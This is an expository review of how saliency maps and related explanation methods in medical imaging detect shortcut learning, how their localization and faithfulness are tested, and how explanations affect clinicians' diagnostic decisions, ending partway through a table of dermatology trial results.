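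Developers can also look at many maps together, because a shortcut that a network uses consistently may not show up in every map and may appear in a different place each time. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines saliency maps with segmentation maps, which label the objects in each picture, and summarises the results over a whole dataset. This revealed reliance on a shortcut that hardly affected accuracy. The finding somewhat supports the argument that explanations help developers, although the software can only count objects that it has labels for.

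### One place, several properties

Even a faithful heatmap can leave the shortcut unidentified, because it gives each place one number, whatever its colour, shape or texture. Suppose a skin photograph contains a round purple ink dot. Model A responds to purple and model B to round dark spots, and each gives a melanoma score of 0.70 with the dot and 0.30 without it. Occlusion gives the dot the same score in both models:

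R = 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40

Recolouring the dot dark brown would distinguish the two models. Model A's score would fall to 0.30, while model B's would stay at 0.70. The difference matters because model B would also react to ordinary dark moles. A more accurate heatmap would not help, since both maps are already correct.

Other cues have no particular location. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the overall brightness of an image as an example. The blurred backgrounds are similar, as are the traces of a hospital that Zech and colleagues found in most parts of a radiograph.

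People may not be able to see the cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from several types of scan in which experts see no sign of it. A radiologist who looked at a heatmap of such a cue would see only ordinary anatomy. The researchers' earlier work on brain scans got around this by measuring how well an Alzheimer's classifier's heatmaps lined up with heatmaps for predicting sex or race.

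### Searching through thousands of concepts

TCAV can name a property, but in the planted-shortcut experiments it needed someone to propose the right one. Janizek and colleagues address this by testing up to 20,000 common English words, along with medical terms. They call the method visual concept ranking and apply it to large multimodal models, which take text and images together and answer in words. It has four steps:

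1. A separate model that matches pictures with text scores how well each word fits each image in a sample.
2. For each word, a linear regression finds the direction in the target model's internal activations that best predicts those scores.
3. Software calculates how much the answer would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction.
4. The team repeats the process on resampled sets of images and keeps the words with a clear effect.

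The third step gives word k the score

ψₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇S(aᵢ) · vₖ

where aᵢ is the set of activations for image i, S is the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant", and vₖ is the direction for the word. With 20,000 words, some would seem important by chance, so the fourth step requires a p-value below 0.05/20,000, or 0.0000025.

The team used OpenFlamingo-4B, an open multimodal model, to distinguish normal from abnormal chest radiographs. One of the top concepts was "wiring". The images that matched it best contained pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. Like chest drains, these are signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

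For skin lesions, the search returned "tattoo" and the medical term for small bleeds under the skin. The matching images showed blue and purple ink. Nobody had given the software any information about ink, so this was a real search for an unsuspected cue, although Winkler and colleagues had found the same shortcut in a different model years earlier.

The researchers then added four purple dots to generated pictures of skin. The dots made "malignant" more likely on both lighter and darker skin when the prompt contained no example diagnoses, but only on darker skin when it contained examples. This shows that a new prompt can change which patients a shortcut affects, without any retraining. The experiment does not show how often ink would change a real diagnosis, because the pictures contained no lesions.

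Janizek and colleagues also tested visual concept ranking on simple shapes for which they could measure the true effects. In one experiment, a feature counted against an answer during training but was correlated with it in the images used for the search. Visual concept ranking got the direction of the effect right in 92% of 60 runs. A method that only correlated words with the model's outputs was right in 18%, because it picked up the pattern in the search images instead of what the model had learned. Visual concept ranking failed on position, such as whether a shape was on the left or the right, which heatmaps show well.

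The names the method returns can be misleading. "Hair" turned out to mean scalps, so someone has to look at the matching images. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on most commercial systems. It can only find cues that its vocabulary covers and the matching model recognises, so it could easily miss a scanner's noise pattern.

### Comparing images with and without chest drains

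A tester who suspects that a model relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lung can compare its results for patients with and without them. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an early example by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, in which a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH radiographs had an AUROC for collapsed lung of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

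Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in MedCLIP, a model that learned from medical images and text. On the NIH images they found a much smaller gap, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The smaller gap is less reassuring than it looks, because they had also split the images without a collapsed lung by whether a drain was visible.

In the earlier example, a network detects only drains, which appear in 80 of 100 images with a collapsed lung and 5 of 100 without. If the tester compares the collapsed lungs with all the other images, the AUROC is 0.975 for those with drains and 0.475 for those without, so the shortcut is obvious. If the tester instead compares images with drains only to other images with drains, and images without drains only to others without, the AUROC is 0.5 in both groups. On this second test, a network that used both the lung and the drain could get similar,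 fairly good scores in the two groups. A more demanding test compares images of collapsed lungs without drains to images of patients who have drains but no collapsed lung. The network that detects only drains would have an AUROC of 0 on this test.

The main aim of the MedCLIP study was to find where in the network shortcuts appear. Pedersen and colleagues froze the part that processes images and attached 17 linear probes, simple classifiers that each make a diagnosis from the output of one stage. They then tracked each probe's confidence, measured as the distance of its output from 0.5. In earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts, small objects had raised confidence in late layers, and noise across the whole image had raised it in early ones.

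For collapsed lungs in the NIH images, the network's confidence stayed low until the 13th of 16 blocks and then rose, which Pedersen and colleagues consider consistent with a local shortcut such as a drain. But it also rose for collapsed lungs without drains, so a late rise could mean that the network recognises the disease at that stage. In Spanish radiographs from two makes of scanner, confidence jumped at the third block, as it would for a diffuse cue such as scanner noise. However, the test set had only four collapsed lungs from one of the makes, and that make's images also carried a letter "R" in the corner. The researchers concluded that they could not tell which kind of shortcut it was.

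They also found that the drain labels were unreliable. For images without a collapsed lung, another network had supplied the labels. The team looked at five of these images and found drains in three that were labeled as having none. Such errors can make a subgroup test fail, and refining the statistics is of little use until someone has checked the labels.

### Altering the image or checking the dataset

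The most direct evidence in these studies came from changing one thing in an image and running the network again. Winkler and colleagues used ink on real skin, and DeGrave and colleagues moved markers. Neither needed access to the network's internals. But removing a pacemaker or changing a patient's apparent age is harder than swapping a marker, and *RoentMod* notes that text-guided image generators sometimes add unrequested features. If the new image also contains a faint shadow on the lung, a change in the score is only weak evidence about the pacemaker's effect.

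Developers can also look for shortcuts before training the diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that respond only to one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the rest, a diagnostic model could use that property as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both available as shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. Developers still have to choose which properties to test, and finding a shortcut in the data does not prove that a particular model uses it. But the check could have revealed the problem in COVIDx before anyone trained a model on it.

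## Tests of medical explanation maps against expert markings and model errors

A doctor who sees a heatmap over a scan may believe that it marks the disease, that it marks what the network used, and that a map in an odd place would indicate a wrong output. Each belief needs its own test, because one can be true when another is false. If a network identifies collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them, a map that accurately shows what the network used may mark the drain and miss the collapsed lung. If the network mistakes a harmless shadow for a tumour, an accurate map covers the shadow and looks much like the map of a real tumour, so its position doesn't reveal the error.

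### Finding the disease

The pointing game is the simplest test of localization. A radiologist outlines the disease, and the map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside the outline. Overlap scores use the whole highlighted area. The usual one, intersection over union, divides the area that the highlighted region and the outline share by the total area they cover. If a highlighted area of 400 pixels and a lesion of 200 pixels share 150 pixels, they cover 450 in total, and the score is 150/450, or 0.33.

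In 2022 Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten conditions common in chest radiographs. All seven consistently did worse than the radiologists, according to a Harvard Medical School news article. Chapagai and colleagues later used that team's markings for 520 findings in Stanford radiographs to test Grad-CAM maps from two models. The map's peak fell inside the marked outline for 57.5% of the findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer. Radiologists who marked the most representative point of each finding hit the outline 88.8% of the time.

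The averages combine very different results for different findings. The peak of DenseNet-121's map landed on 96% of the enlarged hearts in the NIH images, but on only 5% of the cases of pleural thickening (a thickened lung lining) in the Hanoi images. The heart is large and always in about the same place, so a peak that lands on an enlarged one is weak evidence that the map can locate abnormalities.

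Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured how much of a localization score comes from a finding's typical position. Qiu drew a box around the highlighted area and compared it with boxes of the same size at a shifted position, a random position and the centre of the image. The original box had to score higher than the best of these controls. Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM met this test for two to four of seven findings on the NIH radiographs and two of eight on the Stanford ones. Three radiologists met it for four to seven findings. For enlarged hearts, a fixed box was right every time, and excluding this finding lowered class activation mapping's average score from 0.49 to 0.42.

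Box size also limits the overlap score. The typical class activation box was 5.9 times as large as the radiologist's, so its intersection over union could not exceed 1/5.9, or about 0.17, even if it covered the lesion completely. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of a model that drafts radiology reports, calls overlap the wrong measure because a map can mark the right region without tracing the lesion's edge.

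*From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports a much better figure for a chest radiograph system in Thailand. The system's heatmaps located 77.9% of lesions in 4,549 annotated cases, at a stated intersection over union of 0.5. But the lung nodule results don't fit the usual definition of that score. The heatmaps located 83% of nodules, although on average only 13% of a heatmap's area lay on the nodule. Intersection over union can't exceed that share, so most of the nodules could not have reached 0.5. The rule for counting a hit was probably more lenient.

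Good localization is also a poor guide to which network diagnoses best. *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* covers three networks and 384 radiographs that showed a tumour. ConvNeXt-Tiny was the best classifier overall, but its Grad-CAM maps overlapped the tumour in only 24% of images, against 78% and 79% for the other two. The low overlap could mean that ConvNeXt-Tiny relied on a shortcut, but localization scores cannot establish whether it did.

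Improving a map's localization can even make it less faithful to the classifier. Qiu multiplied the class activation map by a second map, which marks places that look unusual compared with 1,000 other radiographs. In an exploratory analysis, the combined map overlapped better with radiologists' markings on both datasets. But when Qiu covered parts of the image, the combined map matched the changes in the classifier's output less well than class activation mapping or Grad-CAM did. This is unsurprising, since the second map comes from a different network, which never learned disease labels and played no part in the classifier's decision.

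### Removing what the map marks

Researchers often measure faithfulness with a deletion test. Software removes parts of the image, from most to least important according to the map, and records the network's confidence in its answer after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall early, so the area under the curve of confidence against the amount of image removed should be small.

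If the software removes a quarter of the image at a time and confidence goes from 0.90 to 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the area under the confidence curve is about 0.38. A map that ranked the most important quarter third might give 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.10, for an area of about 0.61. In an insertion test, the software starts with an empty image and restores the most important parts first, so a larger area is better.

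In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues applied both tests to networks that sort brain tumours in MRI slices into three types. They trained some networks normally and others with an extra penalty that encouraged the Grad-CAM map to move with the image when the image was cropped or flipped. The penalty raised the share of maps whose peak fell on the tumour from 27% to 36%. Results on the faithfulness tests were mixed, as the insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78 but the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41. A third test, which removes whole regions, gave 0.57 for both kinds of training.

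These networks may have been able to classify the images largely without the tumour. For pituitary tumours, accuracy was above 94% with either kind of training, although the map's peak fell on the tumour in only 7% of images with normal training and 13% with the penalty. Earlier researchers had shown that the rest of the slice is enough to predict the tumour type in this dataset, partly because of which anatomy the slice shows. A map that missed the tumour could therefore have been faithful to what the network used.

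The result of a deletion test also depends on what replaces the missing parts. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven saliency methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They replaced patches with black, white or the darkest value in the image. They also tried attention masking, which excludes a patch from the transformer's calculations. The table gives the deletion scores (lower is better) for three of the methods and for removing patches in random order.

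| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method was clearly better than a random order. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, so the network probably reacted to how strange the image looked, regardless of which patches were missing. With attention masking, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights, both did far better than random. A team that tested only with black patches could have concluded that all the maps were worthless. HiResCAM, which is provably exact for some convolutional networks, did worse than Grad-CAM on this transformer, where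 the proof doesn't apply.

Comparisons between methods can also be unfair because Grad-CAM maps the evidence for one answer, such as "malignant", while methods that use only attention weights make the same map whatever the answer. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM over the three answers, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind the attention-only methods it had outperformed. The network was right on only 57% of the 116 test scans. A map can be faithful to a poor network, but the methods might rank differently on a better one.

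Attention masking seems the best of these tests because it doesn't show the network an unnatural image. But it works only for transformers, and most of the radiology studies here used convolutional networks. For convolutional networks, a faithfulness score means little unless the researchers also report the result of removing parts of the image at random, and whether the ranking stays the same when the removed parts are filled in differently.

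### Maps in dense breasts

Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do, so it can hide them. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, examined whether patients with dense breasts also get worse heatmaps, and tested localization and faithfulness separately. The study used 15 classifiers, five from each of three architectures, trained to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Across 1,345 views containing a cancer, Grad-CAM's peak fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 58% of the non-dense breasts and 44% of the dense ones.

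Large lesions are easier to hit by luck, so Jaheen also compared the saliency per pixel in the lesion with that in the rest of the breast:

λ = log₂ (saliency per pixel in the lesion / saliency per pixel elsewhere)

If a lesion fills 2% of the breast and receives 8% of the saliency, the ratio of saliency density inside the lesion to that outside is (8/2) / (92/98), or about 4.3, and λ, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, is 2.1. A uniform map, which is uninformative, scores 0 for a lesion of any size. For Grad-CAM, λ was 0.86 lower in dense breasts, so the ratio was 45% lower.

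Much of the gap came from the kinds of cancer in each group. Calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks) were present in 59% of the cancers in dense breasts and 32% of the other cancers, and the maps located them much less well than solid masses. After Jaheen adjusted for this and other differences between the cases, the Grad-CAM gap shrank from 0.86 to 0.15, which is compatible with no gap. The gap for occlusion maps fell from 1.27 to 0.56 and remained statistically significant. However, most of that remaining gap came from one architecture, and it was no longer significant when Jaheen adjusted each method separately.

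The adjustment may remove part of a real effect. If dense tissue hides masses, radiologists will find fewer of them there, so the high share of calcifications is itself a result of density. In any case, patients receive the unadjusted maps.

The maps nevertheless passed a test of faithfulness. In 94% to 99% of views, removing the highest-ranked pixels lowered the malignancy score more than removing the lowest-ranked ones. Jaheen then filled in the lesion with surrounding tissue and compared the drop in score with the drop from filling in other parts of the same breast. The gap between the two drops was smaller in dense breasts, so the classifiers relied less on the cancer there. The classifiers were also less accurate in dense breasts, with an average AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.820 in the others.

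Some of the maps that missed the cancer therefore probably showed correctly that the classifiers were using other tissue. A developer could learn from this that the classifiers have trouble with dense breasts. But every image contained a lesion that a radiologist had already found, so the experiment did not test cancers that dense tissue hides completely.

### Wrong flags at three hospitals

Developers often suggest that a doctor can spot a wrong output by its heatmap. *TrustNet*, which describes a network for detecting strokes in CT scans, reports, based on six images, that the maps covered the stroke when the network was right and unimportant tissue when it raised a false alarm.

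An explanation map can highlight signs of disease even when the network's answer is wrong. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* examines a network that grades damage to the retina from diabetes. For one grade of disease, Grad-CAM highlighted hard exudates, a typical sign of the damage, in 206 of 238 correctly graded images (87%) and 147 of 177 wrongly graded ones (83%). In one mammogram in *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, the heatmap overlapped a cancer that the network missed, with a score of only 0.087, and that 63% of the human readers got right.

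Chapagai and colleagues tested heatmaps as error warnings on a much larger scale. They examined 303,768 decisions by each of two networks, each decision about one finding in one radiograph from the NIH, Stanford or Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false positives, depending on the hospital and the network, so a reliable warning would have been very useful.

They summarised each map by its anatomical enrichment:

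E = (share of the attribution inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

Software outlined the region around the lungs and heart. E is the share of the attribution that falls inside this region, divided by the share of the image the region covers. If 72% of the attribution falls inside a region that covers 45% of the image, E is 0.72/0.45, or 1.6. A uniform map scores 1. Dividing by the region's share of the image adjusts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest, which could otherwise give the same behaviour different scores.

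The team specified three hypotheses before the analysis: that maps of the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital, that maps for wrong flags would be less concentrated than maps for correct ones, and that adding enrichment to the network's confidence would improve failure detection at new hospitals.

DenseNet-121's maps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. The transformer's maps became more concentrated in some cases and less in others. A hospital might use such shifts to notice that its images differ from the training data, but it could not tell from them whether the network had become less reliable.

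Enrichment hardly differed between correct and wrong flags. For DenseNet-121, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both at every hospital. The table gives the AUROC for ranking correct flags above wrong ones, with the margin as the measure of confidence. The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to a detector that already used the margin and the agreement between the outputs for a radiograph and its mirror image.

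| Network and hospital | Confidence | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

The confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any of the hospitals, so any benefit from this use of the maps was too small to matter.

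In Hanoi, adding enrichment to the error detector made DenseNet-121's errors harder to detect. The team had fitted the detector on half of the NIH test patients. Among those patients, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at equal confidence, so the detector treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often correct. LIME and SHAP maps showed the same reversal between the two hospitals, so it was not specific to Grad-CAM.

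Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings. In the NIH images, flags for an enlarged heart had a median enrichment of 1.94, against 1.44 for infiltration (hazy patches in the lung). DenseNet-121 flagged infiltration in 195 of the Hanoi radiographs, but the radiologists there had labelled only 58 images with it, so at least 137 of these flags were wrong. Many wrong flags with spread-out maps make concentration look like a sign of correctness, even if the maps for correct infiltration flags are no more concentrated than those for wrong ones. When the team looked at findings one at a time, DenseNet-121's enrichment beat chance in only 3 of 20 combinations of finding and hospital, while confidence did so in 14.

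In an exploratory analysis, Chapagai and colleagues calibrated the detector on a hospital's own labelled cases. Enrichment still did not reliably improve results for flags. It helped somewhat with missed findings, raising the AUROC for detecting them at Stanford by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer. Missed findings tended to have more concentrated maps than correctly unflagged ones, because the network had found evidence in the chest but not enough to cross the threshold. The team thinks a hospital would do better to use its labelled cases to reset its thresholds.

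Confidence was a better indicator of false flags than the explanation maps were, but still a modest one. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's 1,160 flags were false. Keeping the half with the highest confidence lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it only to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting flags by enrichment raised the false share slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

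Even the better filter would discard about a third of the correct Hanoi flags. It would keep 580 flags, of which about 336 would be correct, compared with 504 correct flags in the full set. A hospital could reasonably use confidence to decide which flags a radiologist should check first, but not to delete the rest.

Enrichment is also a crude summary of a heatmap. A map that marks the left lung when the disease is in the right one still scores as plausible, though a radiologist might notice the mistake at once. No radiologists took part in the study, so it did not test what they would have seen. But a network that mistakes a normal shadow in the lungs for disease will usually produce a map over the lungs. For networks like DenseNet-121, the full map only redistributes the score across the image, so a confident mistake comes with strong evidence somewhere in the image, and in these data it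 was usually in the chest. The noisy NIH labels add some uncertainty, since some flags counted as false were probably real findings that the labels had missed. The conclusion was the same with the Stanford and Hanoi labels, which came from panels of radiologists.

### Heatmaps on polyps

Thijssen, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) reported a more favourable result for colonoscopy in *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence*. They used four algorithms to label 376 colorectal polyps, small growths in the bowel, as benign or premalignant, based on 2,133 images from two Dutch hospitals. They checked the labels against laboratory analysis of the tissue. A physician had outlined every polyp, so the team could calculate what percentage of the Grad-CAM heatmap lay on the polyp.

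In all four algorithms, a diagnosis was more likely to be correct when a higher percentage of the heatmap's area was on the polyp. Each extra percentage point multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by between 1.013 and 1.039. Ten extra points would multiply the odds by 1.14 (1.013¹⁰) in the algorithm with the weakest association and by 1.47 (1.039¹⁰) in the one with the strongest. Starting from each algorithm's average accuracy, that would raise the chance of a correct diagnosis from 79% to about 81% in the first and from 77% to about 83% in the second.

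The share of the polyp that the heatmap covered mattered less. The most accurate algorithm was slightly more likely to make a correct diagnosis when its heatmap covered less of the polyp, perhaps because its heatmaps highlighted small, informative parts.

The colonoscopy results conflict with the chest radiograph results less than they seem to. Every image in the colonoscopy study contained a polyp, and the algorithm only had to classify it, so a heatmap on the bowel wall was clearly misplaced. When an algorithm falsely flags disease on a chest radiograph, there is no lesion for the heatmap to miss. The polyp outline was also a much smaller target than the whole chest region, which made misplaced heatmaps easier to detect. An automatic warning would need software to outline the polyp first, which is feasible because polyp detectors already exist.

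The polyp result may partly reflect the mix of cases. Only 7% of the polyps were benign, so a correct answer was nearly always "premalignant". Thijssen and colleagues adjusted for polyp type, but their result may still mostly show that the algorithms were more likely to answer "premalignant" when the heatmap was on the polyp. Even the best algorithm was right on only 79% of images, while calling every polyp premalignant would have been right for 93% of polyps.

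Thijssen and colleagues did not include the algorithms' confidence in the analysis. Heatmaps might stray off the polyp when confidence is low, in which case the confidence score would give the same warning without a heatmap. To test this, researchers would have to compare images with equal confidence but different heatmap positions, then repeat the comparison at another hospital.

Thijssen and colleagues recommend that endoscopists consider moving the camera and taking another picture during the examination when much of the heatmap lies on tissue surrounding the polyp. They didn't test whether the second picture leads to a better diagnosis, or whether a new picture would help just as much when the heatmap was already on the polyp.

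## Trials of clinicians reading images with and without explanations

A heatmap that fails as an automatic warning might still help a doctor, who can see at once whether it covers the wrong lung. To test this, researchers have to compare clinicians' decisions on images with and without explanations. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, most of them heatmaps.

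Few of the studies were rigorous. The median number of clinicians was ten, and the reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than ten as having a high risk of bias. They rated only eight studies as low risk. Those eight include a survey of 97 clinicians that did not measure their diagnoses, and an experiment whose 118 participants were not medical experts. Only four of the 51 studies took place in clinical practice. In one, 45 emergency physicians saw an AI's predictions of COVID-19 pneumonia, with Grad-CAM heatmaps, during routine work. According to the review, the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

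### Ratings and decisions

Clinicians generally like explanations. Of the studies that directly measured each outcome, 25 of 33 found that explanations helped clinicians understand the AI, 24 of 33 found that they increased trust, and 20 of 22 found that clinicians considered them useful. Such ratings are weak evidence of better decisions. A study of 27 ophthalmologists, for example, found that they often overestimated how well they understood an AI's output.

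The results for diagnosis look almost as good, with 23 of 34 studies reporting better performance. But some of these studies compared doctors who had an explained AI with doctors who had no AI at all, so the AI's answer could account for the whole improvement. In a study by Jin and colleagues, which the review counts as positive, most of the improvement came with the AI's prediction alone. Thirty-five neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and SmoothGrad heatmaps.

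If every neurosurgeon read every scan, they made 875 readings in total. Showing them the AI's prediction added about 45 correct readings. Adding heatmaps produced about seven more, a gain too small to be statistically significant. Of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed because of the heatmaps, 31% were wrong.

More explanation can make diagnosis worse. Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed AI help in diagnosing breast cancer, adding confidence scores and then maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians did best with the simplest version. The extra detail made the output harder to understand and did not change how much they trusted it.

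Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice. Two reported that explanations did, and both used designs that make clinicians weigh alternatives instead of looking at a heatmap. Two reported harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

In a larger experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced over-reliance. Ud Din and colleagues left this experiment out of their counts because people had designed the explanations by hand. However, designers can make such explanations as clear as they like, so the coarseness of Grad-CAM is unlikely to explain the failure.

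### How two kinds of error add up

Suppose an AI answers yes or no for 100 scans and gets 80 right. A reader who sees its answers rejects 15 of the 80 correct ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. In a yes/no task, rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one, so the reader and AI together get 65 + 12 = 77 right, three fewer than the AI alone.

More generally, the accuracy of the pair is

a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o)

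where a is the AI's accuracy, u is the share of correct outputs that the reader rejects (under-reliance), and o is the share of wrong outputs that the reader accepts (over-reliance). Here a is 0.80, u is 15/80 and o is 8/20.

An explanation could help the reader tell right outputs from wrong ones, which would lower both u and o. If the reader then rejected only 10 correct outputs and accepted only 5 wrong ones, the pair would score 85 and beat the AI. But an explanation might instead make the reader more likely to accept any output, right or wrong. If it led the reader to reverse a third of all rejections, the reader would accept 5 more correct outputs and 4 more wrong ones, and the score would rise from 77 to 78. A trial that reported only this score would show a small improvement, even though the reader would now accept 12 of the 20 wrong outputs instead of 8.

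The same persuasion lowers accuracy when the AI is worse. If the AI were right on 60 scans and the reader rejected the same shares of correct and wrong outputs as before, the pair would score about 73. If explanations then persuaded the reader to accept a third of the rejected outputs, the score would fall by about four points. An overall gain from explanations is therefore weak evidence of what would happen with a different model, or with the same model at a hospital where it performs worse. Researchers need to report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect advice.

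### Annotated bleeds on head CT

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, examined both kinds of error in detecting bleeding inside the skull. The participants in the trial, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in 2026, were 50 radiologists and 75 novices (other physicians and medical trainees). Each reviewed 50 head CT scans in three separate sessions, with no AI, with the AI's answer alone, and with the answer plus annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was right in 80% of cases, according to *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026).

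Rejecting correct advice harmed performance more than accepting wrong advice did, and readers tended to reject correct advice when they were uncertain. Annotated advice reduced these rejections and improved performance, particularly on the more difficult scans that contained a bleed.

The accuracy of the advice probably explains part of the first result. With four correct answers for every wrong one, readers had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. The reader in the worked example accepts 40% of the wrong outputs and rejects only 19% of the correct ones, but the rejections still cause nearly twice as many errors. If the AI were right on only 60 scans, over-reliance would cause more errors than rejecting correct outputs.

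Correct annotated advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with reading unaided. A reader who would be right on 80% of scans alone would be right on about 88% with such advice. The 1.84 figure leaves out scans with wrong advice and combines the benefit of being given the right answer with any benefit of seeing where the bleed is, so it overstates what the annotations contributed. Readers rated annotated advice as slightly more useful than the plain answer. They did not read significantly faster with it, perhaps because they spent time checking the marks.

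### Marking a finding and explaining a model

When a model draws a box around a suspected bleed, a radiologist can check whether the box contains blood or something that resembles it, such as a calcium deposit. The box does not show how the model found the suspected bleed.

Two networks could draw the same box even if one responds to the brightness of fresh blood and the other to a shortcut such as swelling of the scalp. A radiologist who confirms that there is blood is right to accept either output, but she cannot tell which kind of network she is using. The box may even come from a separate part of the software, trained on outlines that radiologists drew, so it need not reflect what drove the diagnosis.

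In an online experiment, 220 physicians in the United States each read eight chest radiographs with advice from a supposed AI, six times correct and twice incorrect. Radiologists, not a model, had prepared the advice and the explanations. Some physicians saw boxes around the relevant areas, while others saw a typical image of the suggested disease beside the patient's radiograph. A trial of boxes can therefore show that people decide better with them without supporting the claim that doctors need to know a model's visual strategy.

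When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical images. When it was incorrect, they were right 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with typical images, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. Boxes that pointed to the right place changed what doctors decided, even though they could not have been faithful to any network.

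### The missing comparison

The experiment had no group that received advice alone, so it can't show whether boxes are better than no explanation. Many other designs have the same gap. *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)* (2026) reports a trial with 30 readers from four National Health Service trusts, who interpreted 150 head CT scans without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with it. Their sensitivity, the share of critical abnormalities they found, rose from 82.8% to 89.7%. Their specificity, the share of scans without an abnormality that they correctly cleared, fell from 84.5% to 78.9%.

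Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them with a critical abnormality, those changes would mean about seven more abnormalities found and 50 more false alarms. According to the full trial report (Novak, 2026), the software marks abnormal slices with an overlay. The trial had no group that saw the software's answer without the overlay, so nobody can tell whether the overlay helped readers find abnormalities, caused the false alarms, or did neither.

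*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested annotations on chest radiographs. Physicians from internal and emergency medicine improved significantly with the annotations. Radiologists improved only slightly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. All the advice in the study was correct, so anything that made doctors more willing to agree with it would have looked beneficial, and the study could not detect over-reliance.

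A good trial needs at least three conditions: no AI, AI without an explanation, and AI with one. The head CT trial and the neurosurgeon study had all three. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues also included a diagnosis without an explanation in their experiment on written explanations for radiologists. A fourth condition, with heatmaps taken from a different network, would help separate the effect of a faithful explanation from that of any convincing mark on the image.

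### Skin photographs

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four displays. All participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. *Nature Medicine* published the research in August 2026. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author, had argued in 2021 that current explanations offer false hope.

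In the first experiment, 623 members of the public decided whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI that was right on ten of them. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI. The table gives the change for each display in percentage points.

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
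| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
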